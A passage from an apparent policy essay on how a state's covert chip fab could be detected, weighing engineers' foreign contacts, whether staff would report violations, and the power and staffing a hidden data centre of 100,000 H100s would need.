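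Experienced chip engineers also tend to have former colleagues abroad who would notice if several of them disappeared. South Africa sent nuclear staff to Europe and the United States for training, but chip engineers probably have more foreign contacts because they often change employers across borders. These contacts would be less useful for detecting a fab in a country that could staff it with people trained entirely at home, as China increasingly can.

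Whether engineers report a secret project also depends on whether they think it breaks the rules. South Africa had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while it was building weapons, and no treaty forbids China to build an EUV machine, so people on those projects had no violation to report. Staff at a covert fab would have a violation to report if they understood what they were doing. The National Academies think a state would struggle to deceive nuclear workers when everyone knows that all nuclear activities must be declared. Deceiving chip engineers might be easier, because a fab that makes forbidden chips looks much like one that makes permitted ones, and many countries have legitimate secret work on military chips.

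A covert fab would sell nothing, so outsiders couldn't buy its chips and take them apart, as they did with SMIC's, but the state would still need a data centre to use them. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, over 200 times as much as the National Academies' centrifuge plant, and less efficient 7 nm-class chips would need more for the same computing power. The data centre would need a power supply, builders and technicians, and the state would need AI researchers to make use of it. A count of missing chip engineers would include none of these people, but any of them could expose the project, and some would probably wonder where the chips came from.
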